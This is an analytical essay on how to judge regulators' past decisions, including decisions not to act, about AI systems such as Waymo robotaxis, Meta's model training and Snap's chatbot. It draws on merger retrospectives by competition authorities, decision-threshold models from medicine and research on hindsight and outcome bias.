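# Evaluating AI oversight decisions after the fact, including choices not to act

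## What kinds of decision are being judged, and what counts as a mistake?

Public authorities decide whether AI systems may go on sale, stay on the road or keep processing personal data. A retrospective is a later study of what followed from such a decision and whether it was right. Competition authorities have for decades produced retrospectives on mergers they allowed. The same questions apply to decisions about AI, such as the closing of the first US inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and the US government's mid-2026 reviews of frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time).

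Many of these decisions are choices not to act. An authority that closes a file, or never opens one, lets the system continue, just as it would by signing an approval. A study of only formal approvals would miss these cases.

### Ways of letting a system through

The simplest kind of decision is a clearance, which allows a product, model or transaction to go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration grants one when it lets a company sell software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans.

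A regulator can attach conditions when it clears a project. In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. Meta then made changes, including an easier objection form, longer notice to users and filters on the data, and scheduled training to begin on 27 May 2025. According to the Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta also had to report in October on how well the safeguards were working. The statement does not formally approve the training, but the practical effect was much the same.

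Closing an inquiry is a different kind of decision, because the product is usually in use already. In July 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ended a 14-month investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It had started from 22 reports of possible traffic violations and other unexpected driving, 17 of them collisions. Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, reported that the agency took no further action and cited two recalls, one prompted by a collision with a utility pole and one to help the cars detect chains and gates. (A recall of a self-driving car often means a software update.)

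An authority can also decline to open a case. On the day Meta planned to start training, Hamburg's data protection commissioner decided against urgent proceedings to forbid it in Germany. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* (2025), the commissioner reasoned that a separate German procedure would not settle differences among European regulators, who were planning their own evaluation. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, made a related choice about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In 2021 it found that Clearview had broken the law by collecting Australians' faces without consent, and in early 2024 press reports alleged that the collection was continuing. OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) leaves the 2021 order standing but announces no further action, after the privacy commissioner considered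 whether the office should "invest further resources" in the matter.

Sometimes the authority has no power to investigate. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, began investigating the social network X after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot's account there to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act generally leaves out images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. If this gap was a mistake, it was Parliament's more than Ofcom's. Parliament has since given ministers a power to close the gap, in an act that received Royal Assent in April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter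 Rules Under New Laws*. In December the government was still asking how best to use that power.

More often, an overseer has a power but no duty to use it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, won a case against a complainant, Delo, who said it had unlawfully failed to investigate. The New Law Journal reported the Court of Appeal's view that the ICO must receive and consider a complaint but then has "a broad discretion as to whether to conduct a further investigation".

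### Two errors, unequally visible

Closing an inquiry, declining to open one and leaving a complaint unanswered are all non-interventions. A count of mistakes should group these with clearances, because the AI system keeps operating in each case.

| | The system is harmful | The system is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The authority lets it through** | Wrongful clearance (false negative, error of omission) | Correct clearance or non-intervention |
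| **The authority stops or restricts it** | Correct intervention | Wrongful intervention (false positive) |

A system counts as harmful, and belongs in the left-hand column, if people would have been better off had the authority stopped or changed it. An injury alone is not enough, because any large fleet of self-driving cars will eventually injure someone, and so will the human drivers it replaces. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the authority decided differently. *The costs and benefits of measuring the costs and benefits*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, separates two versions. The counterfactual for valuing a competition authority as a whole is a world without it, while the one for valuing a single decision keeps the authority in place and changes only that decision. Judging the Waymo closure calls for the single-decision version. If NHTSA had kept the file open,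 it would still have had its crash reports and recall powers, and Waymo would still have had its own reasons to fix its software.

A harmful system that stays in use keeps causing incidents, and some of them make the news or put someone in hospital. In October 2025, less than three months after closing an earlier Waymo investigation, NHTSA opened another after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm and near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report and no crashes or injuries, but the agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. The following month NHTSA opened a further inquiry after a Waymo car struck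 and injured a child near an elementary school.

The school bus incident does not by itself show that NHTSA was wrong to close its earlier inquiry in July. The agency had opened that inquiry over other behaviour, namely collisions with objects such as parked vehicles and apparent disobedience to traffic control devices. A critic could fairly reply that a school bus's stop arm is close enough to a traffic control device that the agency should have thought of it. But to show that the closure was a mistake, the critic would also need an argument about what a longer inquiry would have found.

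When an authority stops a harmless system, there is usually no incident, and nobody can observe how the system would have behaved because it never runs. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for what an authority let through. Suppose Meta's eleven-month pause kept a useful and harmless model from Europeans. Most of the people who lost out would not have known they were missing anything. Meta knew and could complain, but a company will probably complain about a justified intervention too, so its complaint is weak evidence that the intervention was a mistake.

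The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) notes that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for regulators to find. With chatbots, some wrongful clearances may therefore stay about as hidden as wrongful interventions.

A reviewer also has to know that a decision was made, and some non-interventions leave much better records than others. When NHTSA refuses a formal petition for a defect investigation, it publishes a notice giving its reasons, as it did after a November 2025 petition about the Tesla Model 3's emergency door releases. Ordinary complaints leave less of a record. Asked for complaints mentioning AI-related terms, Ofcom gave a total of 234 received between November 2023 and May 2026, but said the law forbade it to disclose which platforms they concerned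 (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The total doesn't show how many complaints deserved an inquiry or whether any official considered one. If nobody complained and no official raised the matter, there may be no record at all.

### Three standards for a right decision

A reviewer who knows how things turned out still has to choose a standard. By the outcome standard, a decision was right if people ended up better off than they would have under the opposite decision. By the standard of reasonableness, it was right if it made sense on the evidence the authority had or could have obtained with reasonable effort. By the process standard, it was right if the authority reached it properly, by gathering evidence, hearing the parties and recording its reasons. The three standards often lead to the same verdict, but they can lead to different ones.

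The ICO's decision to close its case against Snap could score well on process and still have had a bad outcome. In June 2023 the ICO began investigating whether Snap had properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, and it issued a preliminary enforcement notice that October. ICO (2024), the full decision, records written representations from Snap in November, a late supplement that the Commissioner accepted, and a hearing on 14 December. This process looks careful. According to ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO closed the case in May 2024 because Snap had now carried out a risk assessment that complied with the law. Snap was therefore also judged mainly on process. By the time the case closed, My AI had been open to all Snapchat users for thirteen months, and the announcement contains no finding on whether the chatbot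 had harmed any of them.

A decision can also turn out well when the process behind it is open to criticism. NHTSA investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because its cars braked suddenly and other vehicles ran into them. The agency found that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of 258. Zoox had updated the software on every affected car by 7 November 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025, and NHTSA closed the inquiry on 31 March. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) cites the recall and the agency's own analysis, which drew on Zoox data showing that the update had resolved the hard braking. Closing the inquiry looks reasonable, since the cars had been driving for nearly five months after the fix. Someone strict about process could still object that the company under investigation supplied the key data and that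 the file mentions no independent test. That objection would apply even if the cars have braked normally ever since.

The Waymo case shows the difference between a decision's outcome and its reasonableness. If the cars were already mishandling school buses in July 2025 and a longer inquiry would have caught it, then NHTSA's decision to close the inquiry had a bad outcome. Officials could not have considered the Atlanta incident, which happened two months later, so the remaining question is whether they made a reasonable effort to find the problem. Since NHTSA itself later thought earlier incidents were likely, a reviewer would want to know whether anyone at the agency had asked Waymo about school buses before July.

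It is harder to judge whether a decision not to act was reasonable, because an authority that declines to act has not necessarily concluded that the system is harmless. The Australian regulator called Clearview's practices troubling in the same statement in which it declined to take further action. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), which refused a request for a recall of Tesla vehicles, explains that the agency may consider its priorities and its chances of winning in court when it answers a petition. Leaving a harmful product alone can be reasonable if the staff did more good elsewhere, so a reviewer needs to know what they did instead.

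### When the risk is high enough to intervene

A simple rule makes the standard of reasonableness more exact. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that a system will cause serious harm. Let *H* be the loss if the authority clears a harmful system, and *C* the loss if it stops a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected losses are then:

- from clearing: *p* × *H*
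- from stopping: (1 − *p*) × *C*

The authority should intervene when clearing has a larger expected loss than intervening, which means *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. This is equivalent to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose *C* is 1 and *H* is 99, so a wrongful clearance is 99 times as bad as a wrongful intervention. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. At *p* = 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.495 from clearing the system and 0.995 from stopping it, so the authority should clear it. If the authority clears a thousand such systems, about five will turn out to be harmful. Those five clearances will look like blunders, but each was the right decision given these probabilities and losses. At *p* = 2%, the authority should stop the system, even though 98 out of 100 systems like it would have done no serious harm. An authority that follows the rule perfectly will therefore make many wrongful interventions near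 the threshold.

The answer depends heavily on *H*. If *H* is 999 instead of 99, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the clearance at 0.5% was a mistake, even though the evidence about the system is the same. Two reviewers who agree on every fact in a file can therefore disagree about the decision solely because they use different values of *H*. The Zoox file contains no figures for *p*, *H* or *C*, so anyone applying the rule has to reconstruct them.

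The rule comes from medicine, where doctors must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, credit it to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980. Felder and Mayrhofer extend the rule to treatments that sometimes fail, which is closer to a regulator's position, since the recalls and conditions a regulator imposes may also fail.

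Partial remedies change which decisions count as mistakes. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 99 as before, suppose there is a third option, which is to impose conditions that cost 0.1 whether or not the system is harmful and prevent 80% of the harm if it is. At *p* = 0.5%, the expected loss with conditions is about 0.2, less than half the loss from clearing outright. Unconditional clearance, which was right when the only alternative was stopping, is now wrong. Stopping outright is also harder to justify, because it beats conditions only when *p* exceeds roughly 4.3%, whereas it beat clearance above 1%. A reviewer who considers only clearing and stopping can therefore wrongly endorse either one.

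The authority may also be able to find out more before choosing. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor tests first. An inquiry is a regulator's version of the test. If a perfectly accurate inquiry added a loss of 0.1, and the authority could not impose conditions, an inquiry would be worth opening for any *p* between about 0.1% and 90%. Real inquiries are slower and less certain, so the true range is narrower, but *p* must still be lower to justify declining an inquiry than to justify declining a ban.

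The rule also treats each case by itself. Stephen Almond of the ICO said the Snap investigation should act as "a warning shot for industry". If other companies did assess their chatbots more carefully as a result, neither *H* nor *C* includes that benefit.

Delay is the other large omission, and the harm it does depends on what the system does in the meantime. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers while NHTSA investigated, so if they were dangerous, the harm continued. Meta's training was on hold while the Irish regulator deliberated, so the loss from that delay was whatever benefit Europeans went without. Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step. Waymo could change how its cars drove by sending new software to the whole fleet, but training is harder to undo. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from the Hamburg commissioner, warns that data used to train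 a model cannot be removed with current technology, and that a later objection protects a user only against future training. The report that the Irish regulator required from Meta was due about five months after training was to begin, so it could improve the safeguards for the next round but could not protect posts already used.

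## How do competition authorities check the mergers they allowed?

Competition authorities also have to act on a prediction about whether a merger will leave customers paying more. If they allow the merger, they can later check what customers actually paid. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Department of Justice, does this both for mergers that nobody challenged and for ones that a court let proceed.

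FTC economists published their first merger retrospective in 1984, on two mergers in the microfilm industry, and about 30 over the following 35 years. The FTC wants to learn from these studies whether it has allowed too many harmful mergers and whether its economists' tools predict price changes accurately. As late as 2009, Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, in *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement*, thought there was "remarkably little empirical evidence" to guide regulators.

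### Comparing prices with and without the merger

Suppose two cement companies merge, and an economist wants to know whether the merger raised prices. The economist first finds a city where the two companies competed, then looks for comparison cities where they did not compete but where costs and demand are similar. The next job is to collect prices in both places from before and after the merger. Finally, the economist works out how much prices changed in each place and subtracts one change from the other. This is the difference-in-differences method:

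estimated effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Here *M* is the average price in the merger's market, *C* is the average price in the comparison markets, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the merger.

If the price of cement goes from 100 to 108 in the merger's city and from 100 to 103 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the merger is 8 − 3 = 5. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 8, which includes the 3 that probably came from something like higher fuel prices. With data on many markets and months, economists usually do the same calculation as a regression, which also gives a standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might have moved the estimate.

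The calculation uses 103 as the price the merger city would have reached without the merger. This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that prices in both places would have changed by the same amount without the merger. The two places can start from different prices.

Nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the merger, so economists look at the years before it. They can run the same calculation as if the merger had happened a year or two earlier, which should give an effect close to zero. Suppose it shows instead that the price of cement in the merger's city was already rising by 2 a year relative to the comparison cities. If the "before" and "after" prices are one year apart, about 2 of the estimated increase of 5 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 3 for the merger. Passing the test is reassuring but not conclusive, because a refinery fire or a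 new tax could hit one city just as the merger goes through, and with only a few earlier observations the test can easily miss a real trend.

The merger can also affect the comparison markets. If higher prices lead customers to buy cement in the next city, prices there may rise too. Suppose prices there would have risen only to 101 without the merger. The true effect is then 7, not the estimated 5. *What can merger retrospectives tell us?* (Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell, 2016) lists this among the reasons to use other methods as well.

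### Other methods

When no single market is a good match, an economist can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several markets. The economist chooses the weights so that the average follows prices in the merger's market as closely as possible before the merger. The price gap between the two after the merger is the estimated effect. The method still fails if something other than the merger causes part of that gap.

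Merger simulation uses a model of how customers and companies behave. The economist estimates how many customers would switch from one brand to another after a price rise, then calculates what prices a merged owner of both brands would choose. Economists can simulate a merger that an authority blocked, whereas difference-in-differences usually needs prices from a merger that went ahead. But simulation relies on strong assumptions, many of them untestable. Mariuzzo and colleagues point out that a simulation always predicts a price rise unless the economist builds in cost savings, so a simulated price rise is partly a product of the model's assumptions.

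Event studies examine share prices around the day a merger becomes public. If a rival company's shares jump, investors may expect the whole industry to charge more, or they may think the rival is the next takeover target. These studies measure what investors expected, not what customers paid. The FTC leaves them out of its bibliography of retrospectives.

Surveys and interviews can cover things that price data miss, such as whether service got worse or new competitors arrived. But respondents may misremember or have an interest in the result, and they too have to guess what would have happened without the merger.

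### The argument over the US record

John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, has spent years collecting US retrospectives. *Retrospectives on Merger Policy* presents an early tally of his, with 50 price estimates from 37 mergers. Prices rose in 36 of the estimates, fell in 2, and showed no clear change in 12. Kwoka deliberately chose mergers that raised some competitive concern, and most of the estimates came from industries with good public data, especially airlines and petroleum. We therefore can't infer from the tally how often mergers in general raise prices.

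John Kwoka's 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, expanded his collection of merger studies to 60, covering 53 transactions. He concluded that US agencies mostly spotted the dangerous mergers but often settled for remedies that didn't work. Prices rose by an average of 7.05% after mergers where the agencies required the companies to sell parts of the business, and by 16.03% where the companies only promised to behave in certain ways. He also thought enforcement had become laxer since the 1980s.

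Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, criticized the book in 2018 in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. FTC staff had contributed many of the studies it surveyed, and the two economists welcomed the idea of such a survey but rejected its conclusions. Kwoka replied, and Vita (2018) answered him in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*.

The most serious objection was about sample size. The averages for remedies came from six mergers with asset sales and four with promises about conduct, and Kwoka later conceded that three cases did not belong in the sample. He said dropping one of them cut the average for asset sales from 7.0% to 5.6%, which was "still quite different from zero". Vita replied that without standard errors, nobody could know whether either figure was more than noise.

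They also disagreed about how to average the studies. Vita wanted to give more weight to precise estimates by weighting each one by the inverse square of its standard error. Suppose one study finds a price rise of 10% with a standard error of 5, and another finds 1% with a standard error of 1. The simple average is 5.5%. The weighted average is about 1.3%, with a standard error of about 1, so the true average could easily be zero. Kwoka thought this technique suited medicine and physics but was not feasible for merger studies. Vita readily found economics papers that use it. Still, Kwoka has a point if mergers differ a lot from one another, because a very precise estimate for one merger is then weak evidence about the others, and the weights should be more equal.

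Vita showed that Kwoka's test of whether enforcement had become laxer left out mergers that the agencies had cleared without a public explanation. With those included, the agencies had cleared half of the transactions in both the 1980s and the 2000s. Leaving unexplained clearances out of a study of leniency is a mistake, and evaluations of AI regulators could easily repeat it, because those regulators also close many files without publicity.

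Vita seems right that a set of at most ten cases can't show that remedies failed, but it can't show that they worked either. Although both critics wrote in a personal capacity, they worked for one of the agencies that the book criticised.

### Same petroleum mergers, different answers

Kwoka's collection included estimates from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Vita complained that the collection left out an FTC staff report that redid the GAO's analysis and got different results. Kwoka replied that the report had not appeared in a journal or a recognised working paper series.

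The dispute had begun in May 2004 with the GAO's *Effects of Petroleum Mergers*, which examined eight oil industry mergers from the 1990s. The GAO made 28 estimates of their effects on wholesale gasoline prices, covering different fuels and both branded and unbranded gasoline. Sixteen were statistically significant increases, of up to 6.9 cents a gallon, and seven were significant decreases. The FTC had cleared several of these mergers only after making the companies sell refineries or filling stations, so the results suggested that these remedies had been inadequate. The FTC's chairman responded that he had "rarely seen a report so fundamentally flawed". Among other things, the FTC objected that for some mergers the period studied before or after the merger covered only summer, when gasoline is usually more expensive, or only winter.

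FTC staff then bought the same price data and tried to reproduce the GAO's results. They came close but did not match them exactly, partly because confidentiality rules prevented the GAO from sharing some of its data and code. The FTC's *Robustness of the Results in GAO's 2004 Report Concerning Price Effects* (2004) describes what happened to the results when staff changed one choice at a time.

| Merger and fuel | GAO's method, as reproduced by the FTC (cents per gallon) | What the FTC changed | New estimate |
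| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosco–Unocal, branded California gasoline | +5.2 | Used 13 wholesale locations in California instead of 6 | +0.03 |
| Exxon–Mobil, branded reformulated gasoline | +1.34 | Subtracted the price change at unaffected locations | about +0.11 |
| Exxon–Mobil, unbranded reformulated gasoline | +0.77 | Same, in two versions | −0.34 and −0.26 |

The GAO used only six California locations because the others sold gasoline with a particular additive only in winter, which made their prices harder to compare over the year. But this left out the San Francisco Bay area, where Tosco and Unocal both had refineries. If the merger had raised prices, one would expect to see an increase there. The FTC found almost no change at the seven excluded locations, which makes it hard to believe that the merger caused the increase elsewhere.

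The GAO's model had a problem with Exxon–Mobil because it did not subtract the price change at unaffected locations. It relied instead on measures such as gasoline inventories to account for other influences on prices. In the cement example, this would mean attributing all 8 to the merger unless the other measures explained the 3. The FTC found that after the Exxon–Mobil merger, wholesale margins on branded reformulated gasoline had risen by roughly 6.8 cents everywhere, including in places where the two companies had never competed. The FTC's approach is clearly better here. Most of the other estimates for this type of gasoline changed little under it, but one merger that had seemed harmless for unbranded gasoline now appeared to have raised its price.

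The GAO in turn criticized an FTC study of the Marathon–Ashland merger. FTC economists had compared gasoline prices in Louisville, Kentucky, with those in Chicago, Houston and Northern Virginia. The wholesale price of reformulated gasoline in Louisville rose by 3 to 5 cents, but the retail price did not. The economists attributed the wholesale increase to new demand from St. Louis, which had switched to the same fuel. The GAO objected that other mergers had affected the comparison cities, that the FTC had not measured demand from St. Louis, and that some of the increase came in 1998, before St. Louis switched.

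FTC staff replied that all three comparison cities gave similar results overall, and that the 1998 increase depended on which city they used. They admitted they had no evidence that St. Louis was solely responsible. Their best argument was that drivers pay the retail price, which hadn't gone up.

Even a cent or two per gallon can matter, since FTC analysis suggests that in some markets a single cent can cost consumers more than $100 million a year. The econometrician Halbert White told an FTC conference the following January that the key issue was whether either side's results were robust. White (2005), in *Robustness and measurement issues in merger event and price-concentration studies*, warned that an approach whose results change with its assumptions is not a sound basis for policy.

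Later studies found smaller price effects. The GAO consulted FTC economists for a new analysis of seven mergers. Its report, *Energy Markets* (2009), found two price increases of about 1 cent, one decrease of nearly 2 cents and four effects too small to distinguish from zero. *Energy Markets* also notes that the FTC completed only three retrospectives of petroleum mergers between 2000 and 2007, when more than a thousand such mergers took place, and the FTC agreed that it should do more retrospectives.

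FTC economists later returned to Tosco, which had bought one refinery near San Francisco in 1997 and sold another in 2000. If concentrated ownership raises prices, prices should have risen after the purchase and fallen by a similar amount after the sale. *Does Concentration Matter?* (Hosken, Silvia and Taylor, 2011) found no evidence of this. A near-reversal like this makes it much harder to attribute the result to coincidence, but few mergers have one.

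### Few proven mistakes in Europe

Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell applied Kwoka's approach to European mergers. They found 22 studies of 27 mergers that the European Commission and national authorities ruled on between 1995 and 2012. Two of the mergers had been studied with both difference-in-differences and simulation, so there were 29 estimates.

| Decision | Estimates | Average price effect | Without the Swedish painkiller merger |
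| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared without conditions | 17 | +5.14% | +0.77% |
| Cleared with remedies | 10 | −0.55% | −0.55% |
| Blocked | 2 | +30.65% (simulated) | +30.65% (simulated) |

The figure for blocked mergers is the price rise that the authorities prevented, if the simulations are right. The two simulated price rises were very different, at 5.3% for the truck makers Volvo and Scania and 56% for two British brewers, so their average means little.

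One merger accounts for most of the apparent harm from unconditional clearances. In 2009 the Swedish authority allowed GSK and AstraZeneca to combine their painkiller businesses, and prices rose by an estimated 42%, or 34% according to a simulation. The authority had expected competition from other types of painkiller, and from new competitors once the pharmacy market was deregulated, but the new competitors didn't come. Economists who advised on the case had predicted a large price rise at the time, which is why Mariuzzo and colleagues treat the clearance as a good example of faulty analysis. A new rule requiring smaller packs probably also contributed to the increase.

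Prices rose by more than 1% in 12 of the 27 estimates for mergers that went ahead. Mariuzzo and colleagues call these potential errors but think very few were genuine. They count a decision as a genuine error only if the authority had the right information and analysed it badly. Prices could also have risen because companies gave false information, because of bad luck, or because a better brand took over the filling stations, and some increases were too small to justify action.

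The researchers found little evidence of genuine errors partly because they did not have detailed information on the investigations, and such evidence would be in files they hadn't seen. They acknowledge that they could not tell which decisions rested on faulty evidence, so their finding is less reassuring than it sounds. A similar review of AI decisions would have the same problem if it relied on press releases and closing notices.

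In the United States, authorities often do this work themselves. Officials wrote or co-wrote more than four-fifths of the studies in Kwoka's collection, but only a third of the European studies. One possible reason is that European courts can review a merger decision afterwards, so an authority that publishes evidence of its own mistake may be giving that evidence to its opponents in court. The UK authority has tried to overcome this reluctance by publicly committing to evaluate at least one past intervention each year.

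### How large a price rise do agencies accept?

Both collections depend on which mergers economists chose to study. One way to avoid this is to study every large merger in a sector. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) came close to doing so in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, for US makers of packaged consumer goods, the kind sold in supermarkets. According to NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*, the study covered 50 deals that were each worth at least $280 million and together affected 126 product markets.

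The average effect on prices was close to zero, between −0.6% and +1.0% depending on the method. This is much lower than Kwoka's averages, probably in large part because he picked troublesome mergers. But the standard deviation was between 4 and 7.5 percentage points, so some mergers raised prices substantially and others lowered them.

The researchers then used a model of enforcement to estimate how large a price increase US agencies will accept. The agencies behaved as if they challenged only mergers that they expected to raise prices by more than a threshold of 4.8% to 6.3%. If so, they knowingly allowed mergers with expected price rises of 3% or 4%. This could be sensible, since court cases are expensive and a merger may bring other benefits, but it would also mean that some wrongful clearances result from the threshold and would happen even with perfect forecasts.

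The study also estimates that with a stricter threshold, the agencies would allow fewer mergers that raise prices and block hardly any additional mergers that would have lowered them, but their workload would be much heavier. This is about as close as the field has come to answering the question that matters for policy. However, the estimate of wrongful interventions comes from the model, because there are no post-merger prices to observe when a merger is blocked (the selective labels problem again).

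The exact threshold is also somewhat uncertain. The first version of *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* put it at 8% to 9% and the average price rise at 1.5%, so the revised version describes noticeably stricter agencies. In both versions, though, a stricter policy would stop more harmful mergers without blocking many good ones.

### How lost hospital cases led to better evidence

During the 1990s, US agencies lost a series of court cases against hospital mergers and largely stopped challenging them. In 2002 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, had his economists study hospital mergers that had gone ahead, to find out what had happened to patients and insurers and to gather evidence for new cases.

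The studies showed that courts had defined hospital markets much too broadly. Courts had relied on the Elzinga–Hogarty test, which sets a market's boundaries based on how many patients cross them. If enough patients travel to hospitals farther away, the market is expanded to include those hospitals, and the merging hospitals then seem to have plenty of competitors. But most patients don't want to travel, so a merged hospital can charge their insurers more even if some patients do travel. The studies also contradicted the courts' assumption that non-profit hospitals would not use their market power to raise prices.

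These retrospectives gave the FTC evidence from real mergers to use in court. Vita and Osinski note that the court cited three of them when the FTC won a 2016 appeal against a merger involving Advocate, a hospital system in Illinois. The studies also helped the FTC choose better screening methods. The economist Christopher Garmon compared actual price changes after 28 hospital mergers with what different methods would have predicted. Methods based on how much patients value each hospital, or on how many would switch between the merging hospitals, flagged harmful mergers better than traditional measures of market concentration.

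The FTC won 13 federal injunctions in hospital cases from 2008 to 2018, compared with 2 from 1997 to 2007. The retrospectives very likely helped, but the comparison has no control group, as the FTC acknowledges in a footnote, so it can't show how much. The agency also brought few cases in the earlier period because it expected to lose them.

The hospital project is probably the most encouraging example in this field for AI oversight. Evidence from mergers that the agencies had failed to stop, or had not tried to stop, changed later decisions. This took years, and it worked because insurers had paid known prices to identifiable hospitals before and after each merger.

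### What price studies leave out

Most retrospectives measure prices over a year or two. Mariuzzo and colleagues collected 48 estimates of price effects in individual years after European mergers, 22 of them for the first year. The average effect was 0.5% in the first year, 7.0% in the second, 3.1% in the third and 2.1% after that. Each average covers a different set of mergers, so the figures don't show how prices change after a typical merger. They do suggest that a study ending after one year could miss most of the harm, and one ending after two could miss a recovery. However, the longer the study runs, the more unrelated events affect its estimate.

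Quality is harder to measure than price, but a price study that ignores it can be misleading. Patients may be better off if a merged hospital charges 5% more but they recover faster, and a price study won't detect the harm if the hospital keeps its prices the same but cuts nursing staff. Some retrospectives measure health outcomes or airline delays, but they are a small minority. Reviews of digital mergers often have no price to measure because the product is free.

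Effects on innovation are even harder to measure, because a merger may stop one of the companies from developing a product it would have launched five years later, and there is no data on products that were never launched. The FTC accepts that it knows too little about such effects. In 2019 it began collecting data for a study of two hospital mergers that had gone ahead with state approval despite its objections. It used its legal power to order five large insurers and the merged hospitals to provide information on prices, quality, access to care, innovation and wages, and it planned to keep collecting for several years.

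Even a study this thorough covers only mergers that the FTC knew about. Companies don't have to report mergers below a certain size, and the FTC cites research suggesting that many of these small deals may harm competition. No official decided to allow them, so a retrospective programme based on the agency's own files will miss them.

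## How can a wrong decision be told apart from a bad outcome?

A price study can show that customers paid more after a merger, but not whether the officials who allowed it made a mistake. To judge that, a reviewer has to work out what the officials could have known at the time. Psychologists have measured how badly people do this when they already know how things turned out.

### How knowing the outcome changes a reviewer's judgment

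Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it really was. Baruch Fischhoff tested for it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the result and each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. On average, people who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while people who had been told the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias remained. Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found the bias again.

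A reviewer with outcome bias may know how risky a decision was and still mark it down because it went badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who performs a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Participants who rated the decision knew everything the doctor had known, so they could learn nothing about its quality from the result. They still rated it higher when the patient lived, even though those the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count. Aiyer and colleagues found the same effect in 2023 with 692 people.

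In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski studied a case closer to a regulator's choice not to act. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told another group that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group judged the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

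A bad result can still be fair evidence of a careless decision when a reviewer knows little about how an authority decided. Suppose half of all clearances are careful and lead to serious harm 1% of the time, while the other half are careless and lead to it 5% of the time. The chance that a clearance was careless rises from 50% to 83% if the cleared system does serious harm, and falls only to 49% if it does not. Serious harm is therefore a good reason to read the file on the decision. Once the reviewer has read it and seen how careful the officials were, the harm should add little further evidence.

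### Two questions about the same clearances

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried to judge the quality of a decision separately from its result. It hired Lear, an Italian economics consultancy, to review digital mergers from 2011 to 2013, most of which the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, had cleared. In *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) asked whether each clearance was reasonable on the evidence that officials had or could reasonably have obtained. They then asked separately how the market had developed. The CMA's *Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets* (2019) describes the project as part of a continual programme of evaluation.

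The best-known case is Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which the OFT cleared in August 2012. Instagram was then a free photo app with few social features and did not compete with Facebook for advertising. The OFT considered whether Instagram might grow into a rival, but concluded that it was not particularly well placed to do so in the short run. It also thought photo apps had little appeal for advertisers because people spent little time on them.

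Argentesi and colleagues thought the OFT might have underestimated Instagram. Its users were already more engaged than those of other photo apps and social networks, and the people the OFT consulted had disagreed about its appeal to advertisers. Most importantly, the OFT had not studied how advertisers choose between platforms. For example, advertisers will pay more to reach people they cannot reach anywhere else, and a merger can give one company control over access to more of those people.

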